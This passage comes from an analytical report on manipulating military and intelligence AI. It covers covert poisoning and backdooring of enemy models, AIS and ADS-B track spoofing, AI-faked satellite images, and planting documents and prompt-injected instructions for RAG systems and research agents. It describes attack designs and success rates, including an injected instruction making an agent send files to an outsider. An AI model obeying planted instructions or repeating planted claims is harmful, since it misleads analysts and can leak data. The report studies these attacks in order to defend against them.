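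### The case for poisoning an enemy's models

Some US officers want the United States to use these methods. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps thesis, urged the United States to invest in attacks on machine learning because the country would soon face autonomous weapons. Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made a more specific proposal in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point. Conti argued that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military models in peacetime, so that their drones misidentify American vehicles if war comes.

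The argument is largely that poisoning is cheap, while checking data and models is expensive for an opponent. An opponent that loses confidence in its targeting software might also go back to slower human decisions. Conti proposes using the US law on covert action as a legal basis. That law requires a formal finding by the president and notification of Congress. The post describes an engineer inside the opponent's programme as the most effective way in, but also the most difficult and the riskiest.

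One objection to poisoning training data is that it could affect civilian systems. Conti would restrict poisoning to military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. That may be possible with an insider in a weapons laboratory, but poisoned data in a public dataset reaches everyone who trains on it, including hospitals, car makers and the US military, which Conti says relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Even a precisely targeted backdoor can harm civilians, because a drone that no longer recognises an army truck may attack another vehicle. Conti accepts that the opponent could then blame the United States.

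The proposal describes poisoning as a way to gain an advantage without open escalation, and as a tactic that opponents will probably try against American models. Discovering a backdoor could also be dangerous. A government that found one in its targeting software during a crisis couldn't tell whether it had been planted as a precaution or to prepare for an attack, and might assume that its other systems were compromised too.

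The effect is also hard to predict. Conti concedes that corrupted data would only make misidentification more likely, and might work best alongside camouflage and decoys. In the CIFAR-10 results, the effect depended heavily on the network, which the attacker may not know. The attacker usually can't test the finished model either, and the opponent may replace it before the war. A commander who sent trucks down a road assuming that a backdoor still worked would be taking a large risk.

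The two promised benefits of poisoning also conflict. A backdoor works only while the opponent trusts its model, but the opponent loses confidence only if it suspects poisoning, and it would then look for the cause. A government could try to spread doubt by hinting at poisoning that never took place. This would avoid the risk to civilians from a corrupted model, but not the risk of escalation.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of a poisoned military model. Hershkovitz describes data poisoning as no longer hypothetical, but none of the memorandum's four main cases involves a poisoned military model. They concern Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to produce abuse in 2016, the work on Wikipedia and a public image collection, a pro-Russian network that spreads false articles, and a research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The lack of a confirmed military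 case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a working backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy tests and both sides would have reasons to keep a discovery secret.

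## False ship tracks, aircraft tracks and satellite images

Data injection, unlike poisoning, works without corrupting the model. If a ship-tracking program receives a well-formed message that puts a destroyer ten miles off the coast, it shows one there, whether or not the message is true. Ship and aircraft broadcasts are among the easiest records to fake. Fabricated satellite images are a newer problem, and they circulated widely during the Iran war of 2026.

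### Broadcasts that nobody verifies

The International Maritime Organization requires passenger ships, and all ships over 300 gross tons, to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, speed and course by radio. The position comes from the ship's satellite navigation receiver, while the crew types in most of the identifying details. Aircraft use a similar system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which a 24-bit code identifies each one.

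Neither system lets a receiver confirm who sent a message or whether its contents are true. For this reason, *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (2025) advises navigators to check AIS against radar and what they can see. An analyst a thousand kilometres away can't see the ship and depends on data services, which merge messages from shore stations, satellites and volunteers' receivers into one map.

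A ship's track can be false because interference shifts the position its receiver calculates, or because its crew changes the position or identity its transponder sends. Someone can also broadcast signals for a ship that doesn't exist, or upload made-up messages to a data service over the internet. Arnsdorf (2013), in *Phantom Ships Expose Weakness in AIS Vessel-Tracking System*, describes how the security company Trend Micro showed that tracks could be faked by sending an imaginary US ferry to North Korea and a tugboat from the Mississippi to a lake in Dallas in two minutes.

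### How software builds a track and questions it

Software can catch the tugboat by comparing each message with the ones before it. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, did this for more than 367,000 vessels, using data from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their program assumes that a ship keeps its speed and heading between messages. If x is its estimated position, v its velocity and Δt the time since the last message, the program expects to find it at

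x + v · Δt

The program flags the new position if it is more than 5 kilometres from that point, is on land, or could be reached only at more than 60 knots. When it flags at least 70% of a ship's positions over half an hour, it records an episode. It then looks for places where episodes on different ships coincide, because navigation interference affects every receiver in range.

The team found 17,936 episodes involving 2,663 vessels, and 31 zones where the episodes clustered. It considers the evidence of spoofing strong in 22 of those zones, 13 of which match incidents others had documented. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, where nobody had reported spoofing, the program typically flagged fewer than one vessel in a thousand.

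One of the newly found zones looks doubtful. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, some by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues suspect a coastal or airborne transmitter. But according to *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a paper on another detection program, jumps along a line of latitude or longitude may come from faults in decoding the messages. Raymaker's team found the same event in a separate public dataset, so a fault at one data provider is less likely, but a problem further upstream is still possible.

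An invented warship that sails at 15 knots along an ordinary route passes all three tests. Raymaker and colleagues also exclude anomalies confined to one ship, because they set out to measure regional interference.

Many other programs learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five types of anomaly that such programs look for: leaving a route, unexpected activity, late arrival in port, two vessels coming close together, and entering a forbidden zone. All five concern a ship's behavior, so if an invented warship enters a forbidden zone, the program raises an alarm about the warship and draws more attention to it than to a real ship on a normal course.

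### Warships that were somewhere else

The best-documented fake tracks date from 2020 and 2021. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* starts with nine Swedish naval vessels that appeared to be on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021, at positions the Swedish navy confirmed were false. An analyst identified a pattern in the technical details of the messages reporting those positions, searched a global database for it, and found similar track segments for nearly 100 US and European naval vessels.

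For 15 of these ships, from seven countries, the analyst could compare the track with a satellite image taken at the same time. None of the images showed a ship at the false position. In one radar image, the 100-metre US survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* was missing from its reported position, although two fishing trawlers about a third of its length were clearly visible nearby. Images taken when the same ships were sending normal messages always showed a vessel at the reported position. The evidence is therefore strong for these 15 ships, while the others share the pattern but lack a matching image.

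The messages probably entered through the internet. Shore antennas appeared to receive them, but satellites never did. A station in Gdynia supposedly picked up a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away and far beyond normal range. In a harmless earlier case, organisers of simulated yacht races fed imaginary boats into a public tracking site, whose data went on to other providers and subscription services. Global Fishing Watch could not establish how the false warships got in and names no culprit.

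Warship tracks are convenient to fake because warships often switch AIS off, so there may be no true broadcast to contradict the false one. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. A live webcam showed both in port at Odesa. Four days later, *Defender* sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia says its forces fired warning shots. *Defender* was broadcasting its position that day, but if it had not been, a false track could have put it much closer to the shore.

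### Shifted or invented: cases from 2025 and 2026

Most of the strange ship tracks of the past two years belong to real ships whose reported positions were wrong. In May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* reported that about 120 vessels appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots while staying in the same place. The article calls this jamming, but a shared false position points to spoofing. Todd Humphreys told Scientific American, in *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, that ships' receivers are perhaps 15 years out of date.

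Shifted positions also create false events. Software that looks for smuggling records a meeting when two ships come close together. If n ships appear at the same point, the number of pairs is

n · (n − 1) / 2

so 120 ships can produce 7,140 meetings that never happened. Windward's *Beyond AIS* counts 3.35 million false meetings since the war began on 28 February 2026. Windward sells an alternative to raw AIS data and has an interest in a large number, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

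Raymaker and colleagues found that the tanker *Hyperion*, under sanctions for carrying Russian oil, reported positions inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normally, so its crew was probably falsifying the data. They counted between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably did the same, depending on how strict the test was. Reporting a false position attracts less suspicion than not reporting at all, which insurers and ports treat as a warning sign. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* describes a general shift from switching AIS off to manipulating it.

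Wholly invented ships are harder to interpret. *Silent Shadows* (O'Neil and Shats, 2026), a study for the Institute for the Study of War, describes a signal named "Russian Warship 532" that appeared around Taiwan, Korea and China from late August 2025. It seemed to travel faster than any ship could. On 17 September it moved together with a Chinese fishing boat before disappearing, and several other boats appeared to carry the signal at other times. O'Neil and Shats think China may be testing its neighbours' reactions or cluttering their view of ship traffic.

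They also cite a "French Warship 2" near Vietnam, which is weaker evidence. *SeaSpoofFinder* discards records with generic labels such as "FRENCH WARSHIP" because they often come with placeholder identity numbers that several transmitters may share. Real navies use generic names too. The match with the fishing boat's movements shows where the Russian signal probably came from, but not who ordered it.

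Some false ship tracks have no obvious purpose. In 2026, invented ships named Jersey Devil 404 and Dead Wallet Crew appeared in AIS data for the Strait of Hormuz, according to *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz*. Seatrade Maritime, which published the article, could not identify who was behind them. Such tracks still add to the number that someone has to check.

### Aircraft with borrowed identities

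A Chinese military drone sent false identities while apparently reporting its true position. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the drone, with the call sign YILO4200, had made at least 23 flights since August 2025 while sending other aircraft's identity codes. It usually appeared as a Belarusian cargo plane. On one flight it first appeared as a British Typhoon fighter and changed identity three times in about 20 minutes. On 18 November, the real cargo plane took off for Tehran while the drone was using its code.

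When the British code first appeared, UK Defence Journal thought a misconfigured transponder was possible. Repeated code changes in flight make that unlikely, and the tracking site Flightradar24 told Reuters that it didn't look like a programming mistake. The false codes hid the drone poorly, because it kept its own call sign and observers recognised it from that. Chinese military drones also usually transmit nothing. Several analysts suspected a trial of the technique, which fits these facts better than an attempt to hide.

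Aircraft data can also be fabricated. In January 2026, a tracking site displayed a false track for Air Force One. Supercar Blondie's *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States* suggests that someone sent the data through a ground receiver.

Simple checks catch crude cases, as they do at sea. *Observations of Spoofing* (2026) describes looking for different aircraft in the same place at the same time, and for jumps that no airliner could make. Small, steady changes are harder to catch. In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect them. They first trained the networks to predict the next message from genuine flights, then used examples in which they had added 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of speed or one degree of heading with every message.

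The team compared a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with xLSTM, a newer design that keeps a running memory as it processes a sequence. The F1 score in the table combines precision with the share of attacks found. The new attack, which was absent from both networks' training data, made an aircraft appear frozen in place.

| Network | F1, known attacks | F1, new attack | False alarms, known attacks | False alarms, new attack | Delay |
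|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 98.9% | 91.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 7.3 s |
| Transformer | 94.3% | 83.2% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 2.1 s |

These are good results, but attacks were common in the test data. If only one in 10,000 flights in real traffic were false and the xLSTM judged each flight once, its 1.2% false-alarm rate would produce about 120 false alarms for every false flight.

The delay in the table also excludes the time to collect messages. The networks evaluate sequences of 50 messages, and the source data came at ten-second intervals, so each sequence spans more than eight minutes. By the last message, the altitude would be wrong by 4,100 feet. A network may well detect the error earlier, but the reported scores don't show how early.

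Every attack in the experiment altered data from a real flight. The data for an invented aircraft that follows a normal route at a normal speed may contain no anomaly for such a network to find.

### One false frigate, from message to report

Suppose someone uploads a false track of a frigate sailing into territorial waters off a disputed coast. The messages carry a real frigate's identity number, so the data service looks up that number and adds the ship's name, length and photograph. These details are correct, which makes the track look better researched than it is.

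Other services then copy the data, so an analyst finds the frigate on two websites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst initially sees a 10% chance that the frigate is there, and considers a report like this ten times as likely if it is there as if it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 9. One report raises them to 10 to 9, or 53%. A second independent report would raise them to 100 to 9, or 92%. If both websites use the same feed, the second report adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 53%. Software that counts the websites as separate sources, or an analyst in a hurry, will wrongly arrive at 92%.

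Radar measures the object itself, but it can still fail to expose a false AIS track. A radar contact doesn't include a ship's name, so fusion software matches it to an AIS track by position and movement. If a coastal freighter is in roughly the right place, the software may match its radar contact to a frigate's false AIS track. Two kinds of sensor then appear to confirm the frigate's presence, although the radar detected only the freighter.

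*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tests a fusion system that guards against such mismatches. The system combines camera, radar and AIS data, and lowers its confidence in a contact when an expected confirmation is missing or the details don't fit. The researchers added false AIS and radar signals to recorded scenes. The correct confidence for a false contact is 0, so the average error they report equals the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the system gave the false contacts.

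| False signals per scene | Ordinary confidence | With cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The system rejected a lone false signal completely, which accounts for the paper's headline figure of a 100% reduction. With three or five, it still gave the false contacts most of the confidence that an unprotected system would. The defence improved only between three and five false contacts, although Walter and colleagues write that it works better as their number grows. It probably weakens so sharply after one because several false signals can confirm each other. The team assumes that convincing radar spoofing is very difficult, so an opponent might manage only one signal. However, the forger can use the freighter's real radar echo instead of spoofing one, though a check on the contact's size could still reject the match.

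In the last step, writing the report, a language model could state that "a frigate entered territorial waters at 14:10, according to AIS and radar" without making anything up, because that is a fair summary of the fused track. The reader sees neither the upload nor the weak match. Hershkovitz argues more generally that a manipulation needn't persuade the final user if a system the user trusts has already accepted it. To correct the error, someone would have to trace the sentence back to the original messages and check which antenna received them. Global Fishing Watch caught the tanker *Loura B* this way. Its AIS messages placed it in the western Black Sea, but an antenna in the Russian port of Novorossiysk was receiving them.

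### Fabricated satellite images

An edited picture can deceive software in the same way. If someone paints rubble over an intact building in the "after" image, a model that compares images from before and after a strike will report the building as destroyed, even though the model is working correctly.

In early March 2026, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted two images on X that it said showed the destruction of US radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that the post used an AI-altered Google Earth view of a US base in Bahrain, according to the AFP report *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026). AAP's fact-checkers reached the same conclusion in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*. They found the original picture, noticed buildings in the "after" image that were missing from the "before" image, and used Google's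 SynthID tool to detect the hidden watermark that Google's image generators add. Misbar and BBC Verify also rejected the claim, which was plausible partly because two missiles had reportedly hit the base in Qatar.

NDTV's *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War* mentions similar fakes from the war in Ukraine, and DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined others from the Gulf. The Decoder describes social media accounts that pose as open-source analysts and present generated images as intelligence. These images can then reach any service that collects social media posts for paying customers, much as the imaginary yachts reached commercial ship data. Satellite companies deliver their own images directly, so a forger would have to break into the archive or the delivery system to alter them.

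Fake satellite images are harder to expose when real ones are scarce. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that the satellite company Planet Labs delayed its high-resolution images of the Middle East by two weeks, which left fact-checkers without a recent view for comparison. The Tehran Times image was still easy to expose because it was made from a public picture. Fact-checkers could not use the same check on a forgery made from an unpublished picture.

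Finding the watermark is strong evidence that an image was generated, but an image without it may still be fake, because other companies' generators don't add Google's mark. Other detectors look for statistical traces of generation. They are trained on the output of existing generators and may miss a new generator's images, which differ from their training data much as a striped truck differs from the trucks a drone was trained to recognize. A high score on last year's generators is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on this year's. An analyst needs the detector's miss rate on overhead images from current generators, after social media sites have compressed them.

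Even a perfect fake-image detector would pass a genuine picture with a false caption. PolitiFact found people presenting a 2015 explosion in the Chinese city of Tianjin as an attack in the Iran war. It also warns against dismissing real images as AI-generated.

### Did any of this deceive a military system?

These forgeries misled the public, and false data ended up in commercial tracking services. Interference with navigation has also caused physical damage. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its navigation signals were spoofed, and it stayed there for more than five weeks. In January, spoofing had shifted the reported positions of other ships along the same line.

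None of these cases includes public evidence that a false track or fabricated image deceived a military system. The Swedish navy knew where its ships were. Diplomats and analysts told Reuters that the Chinese drone's disguise was unlikely to fully deceive military radar. US forces seized a tanker off Venezuela that had reportedly been sending false positions, according to Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear*. In the Strait of Hormuz, the forces enforcing the US blockade compare AIS with radar, satellite images and radio signals. Gulf News' *Ghost ships, spoofing tactics test US in Strait of Hormuz* quotes US Central Command as saying no Iran-linked ship got through.

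That claim comes from an interested party, and its count would not include ships that went unnoticed. Armed forces also rarely publish their mistakes. A false track can still waste their time, since somebody has to send an aircraft or wait for a satellite to confirm that a patch of sea is empty.

Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that someone had used Google's AI tools to make a widely shared picture of fighter jets painted on an Iranian airfield. The caption said the United States had been fooled into bombing them.

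## Planted documents in systems that search and summarise text

A document planted in an archive that a language model searches can lead to a false report without any malfunction, as the false frigate track did. A ship-tracking program displays every message it receives, but a language model is given only a handful of documents out of millions and has to choose between them when they disagree. A planted document may therefore have no effect. Researchers usually call planting such documents "poisoning", although it doesn't change the model.

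### From question to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first splits the archive's documents into passages, often about 100 words long. A model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. These vectors form the index.

When an analyst asks a question q, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the software gives every passage d a score

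s(q, d) = E(q) · F(d)

where E and F are the encoders for questions and passages, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The software retrieves the k passages with the highest scores, typically five or ten. The language model then receives the question and these passages, with an instruction to answer from them. The score measures how well a passage matches the question and takes no account of whether it is true.

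*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was the first full account of how an opponent could exploit this process. A planted text must score high enough to be among the k passages retrieved, and then lead the model to the opponent's false answer. The team wrote texts in two parts, one to meet each requirement, and compared them with texts that had only one of the parts. For each of 100 factual questions, they picked a false answer and added five planted texts to a database of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved five passages for each question.

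| Content of the planted texts | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question, gives no answer | 100% | 3% |
| States the false answer | 48% | 69% |
| Does both | 96% | 97% |

The attacker had no access to the archive, the search software or the language model. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time when the team reworded the questions, so an opponent has to guess a question's subject in advance but not its exact wording. Guessing the subject isn't hard when the question is where a particular brigade is.

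The 97% success rate overstates how well the attack would usually work. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so almost all the text the model received was planted. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test doesn't show how a model handles conflicting evidence. When Zou and colleagues attacked agents that could search several times before answering, the success rate fell to between 52% and 72%, depending on the question set.

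### One planted passage among ten

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. Korn then tested this attack on four systems built on the model GPT-5-mini, with normally ten retrieved passages and one planted passage that described the correct answer as outdated. A simple RAG system gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The most resistant system, in which the model writes small programs to search all the text on a topic, gave the false answer to 24.4% of such questions. Both had answered about 92% of questions correctly without the planted passage.

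Korn selected questions for which at least one of the ten passages held the right answer, but the others may only have been on the same subject. The planted passage may therefore often have competed with only one other passage that answered the question, which could help explain how it can so often prevail over nine.

Competition of this kind seems to matter far more than the size of the archive. When Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, its success rate was 95% instead of 97%. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) expanded databases with text relevant to the questions, and success rates fell consistently. A planted claim about a small village, which may be the only text on its subject, would therefore probably succeed more often than one about a capital city, which has to compete with thousands of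 pages.

### Agents that search the web

A research agent searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. In tests, the repeated searching has often failed to expose false documents, even though it should.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built an imaginary web of 15,476 articles about invented people and organisations, so that no model could answer from memory. They put one false article at the top of the model's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although its searches and reading were not limited. People given the same task got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it.

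*DRNOISE* (2026) examines why agents fail, using 100 questions that no single true document answers. For one question, the agent has to work out from certificates and delivery records which supplier had a valid safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. The planted document, a short trade review, directly names the wrong supplier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

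| Model | Without the planted document | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record every time. But with the planted document in the archive, it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and found a complete chain of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. It tended to stop searching once it had found a ready answer. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, it answered 91 questions correctly despite the false review.

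This design favours the attacker, because the true records only imply the right answer. When the team replaced some of them with a report that stated it, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the planted document present rose from 12% to 63%. But many intelligence questions resemble the original test. An army doesn't announce that a brigade has moved, so an analyst has to infer it from rail traffic, photographs and radio silence, while a planted report can simply state that the brigade hasn't moved.

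Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often agents adopted a false conclusion in a long report. Across six combinations of agent software and model, the average adoption rate rose from 0% with no misleading documents to 54.7% with one and 61.0% with three, but didn't rise further with five. With three documents, the rate was 61.0% when they were written like research papers and 37.5% when they were written like social media posts. Timing had a larger effect than format. Agents adopted the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the documents arrived at the start of the research, and 85.5% of the time when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

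The models could recognise these documents as false when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues had five models check each document and kept only the documents that all five judged misleading. The agents that adopted the false conclusions ran on three of those same models. Models are evidently better at checking a claim when asked than at noticing, during a long task, that a claim needs checking.

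An attacker may be able to add text to an existing web page instead of creating a new one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that agents researching subjects such as antivirus software and restaurants repeatedly visited the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages. A short text added to one such page appeared in 57% to 76% of the agents' runs on a subject, and 38% to 51% of the finished reports cited it. Agents working on military subjects might depend less on such pages. All these results come from models of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer models may check their sources more carefully.

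### Instructions and false facts

A planted text can also contain instructions to the model, such as to disregard all other documents. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text and can treat part of a document as an instruction. An injected instruction could make an AI agent with access to files send them to an outsider, which false information can't do directly.

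An instruction to a machine looks out of place in a report on troop movements. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which software detected most injected instructions with few false alarms. In their own comparison, planted instructions produced the intended false answer 62% of the time, against 97% for planted false claims, partly because the system retrieved fewer of the instruction texts. Developers can also train a model to ignore commands in retrieved documents, but not facts, since the purpose of retrieval is to supply them.

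### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant text for language models is a group of websites called the Pravda network, unrelated to the Russian newspaper. The French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of its sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers kept the network out of their training text. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 of its sites have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

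Few people read these articles. The Decoder reports that one site has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, inferred that the network's articles were meant for machines and coined the term "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers call this only a potential intent. According to Ridl, VIGINUM also documented that someone had systematically added links to the sites to Wikipedia articles, which can improve a site's position in search results. The network could have other reasons to publish articles that few people read, since automated copying costs little and propagandists may be paid for volume.

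The network may also have slowed down. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR that counted more than 800,000 articles on the German site in three years, or over 700 a day. In June 2026 the site published about 100 a day. Telegram channels accounted for 80% of its sources.

Such articles could affect a chatbot through its training text or through its web search. Centrum.cz cites Souly and colleagues' result for 250 poisoned documents as evidence for the first possibility, but making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it repeat a claim about Ukraine. Planting text for web search is simpler because, as Miller points out in *AI Manipulation*, it works immediately and doesn't require changing the model.

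### Audits that disagree

In March 2025, the US company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots.

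*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit carried out a month later, found much less. Four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions, five of which came from NewsGuard. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Just four answers cited one of these sites in support of a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. But they put each of their own questions to each chatbot eight times, and most chatbots gave nearly the same answer every time, so the 416 answers amount to little more than 52 independent ones.

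Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions that mainstream media hadn't covered. The paper attributes this to data voids, subjects on which reliable text is scarce, and argues that successful grooming would have shown up across all kinds of questions. That argument is reasonable for training but weaker for web search, because a planted article works best where it has no competition, whatever the publisher intended. The paper acknowledges that someone could create a data void deliberately, but chatbot answers alone can't show whether anyone did.

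In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin and under EU sanctions. Demos drew 50 claims from ten articles, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% supported or amplified a claim. Another 31% used the material without mentioning where it came from, and 52% rebutted it, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reports. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but objects that Demos did not show that Russia had designed the websites to deceive AI.

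The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

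| Audit | Basis of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 34% repeated the story |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions, ten of them narrow | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Ten articles from another Russian outlet | 17% supported or amplified a claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 20% and 34% presented a claim as true |

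The audits used different questions, models and definitions, so these percentages don't show a trend. They also don't measure the risk for an ordinary user, who would seldom ask such questions. In the NDR analysis, chatbots cited the Pravda network in two of 30 queries. The audits agree more about where the weakness lies: both *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and GDI find it in subjects that reliable media hardly cover.

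### From one planted text to an intelligence summary

Intelligence analysts routinely ask about such subjects. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's eight answers to the question fell into four categories, from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to stating it as settled fact. An analyst who asked only once wouldn't know that the next answer might contradict the first.

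Claude's answer to the same question was more useful. It attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it had found, from the news agencies Sputnik and TASS, traced back to the ministry. Someone shortening the answer could easily leave out the second point.

Suppose a Telegram channel falsely claims that a brigade has left its base. Twenty websites republish the post in ten languages, and an agency's collection software translates every copy into English. The translations differ in wording, so software that removes duplicates by comparing text may keep most of them. A language model then accurately writes that several outlets report the brigade's departure. A second model condenses this and a hundred other items into a daily summary and writes that the brigade has left, although all the reports come from the same false post.

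If the agency files that summary in its own archive, later searches can retrieve it. Deleting the Telegram post or the websites no longer removes the claim, which now comes from a more respectable source. When the planted text in *DRNOISE* was a hedged, anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer to 54% of the questions it could otherwise answer. This rose to 83% when the same claim appeared in an official audit report.

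The language of a question can affect a model's answer before any translation takes place. 24 Kanal describes an audit by Policy Genome, a Ukrainian-led project, which asked six models seven questions about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. Western models were mostly accurate. The 29% is only two of seven answers, which is too few to measure the difference between languages but is a reason to test a system in every language an agency uses.

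The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports a complaint by Reporters Without Borders that chatbots summarise sanctioned Russian outlets on request without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Summarising propaganda isn't a fault in itself, since analysts who study these outlets need such summaries, but each claim should carry the outlet's name.

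### Would an analyst notice?

An analyst who checks a summary will probably open the document it cites. If that document was planted, the summary passes the check, because the document does contain the claim. The check catches claims that the model made up but not false claims that it copied from a source. To find copied errors, the analyst has to look for evidence that the summary left out, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

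Background reading may not help an analyst catch a false summary. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems draw on many of the same resources, including Wikipedia and scientific collections, so a corrupted entry can mislead both.

Shah and Ozgur's test gives some reason for optimism, because an article that lowered GPT-5's score by almost 47 percentage points lowered the human participants' score by only five. But the participants were not intelligence analysts, and they did the searching themselves, so the result doesn't show how often an analyst would reject a fluent, well-cited summary from a system that had already done the search. Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which analysts and decision-makers receive AI output that is plausible but unreliable. A useful version would give half the analysts the false summary and the other half only the documents, then compare how many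 in each group reached the wrong conclusion.

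## Defending intelligence data and the models that use it

Cryptography can establish who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the record is true. Defenders therefore also need ways to limit the damage from false data they have accepted. The distinction Vassilev and colleagues make between training and deployment also matters here, because even a model trained on clean data can repeat a document that someone forges a year later.

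### What hashes and signatures prove

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It tells organisations to keep a provenance record of where each item of data came from and who has changed it. The record should be append-only, so that people can add entries but can't alter old ones. If software permanently crops a picture, the cropped version goes in as a new entry.

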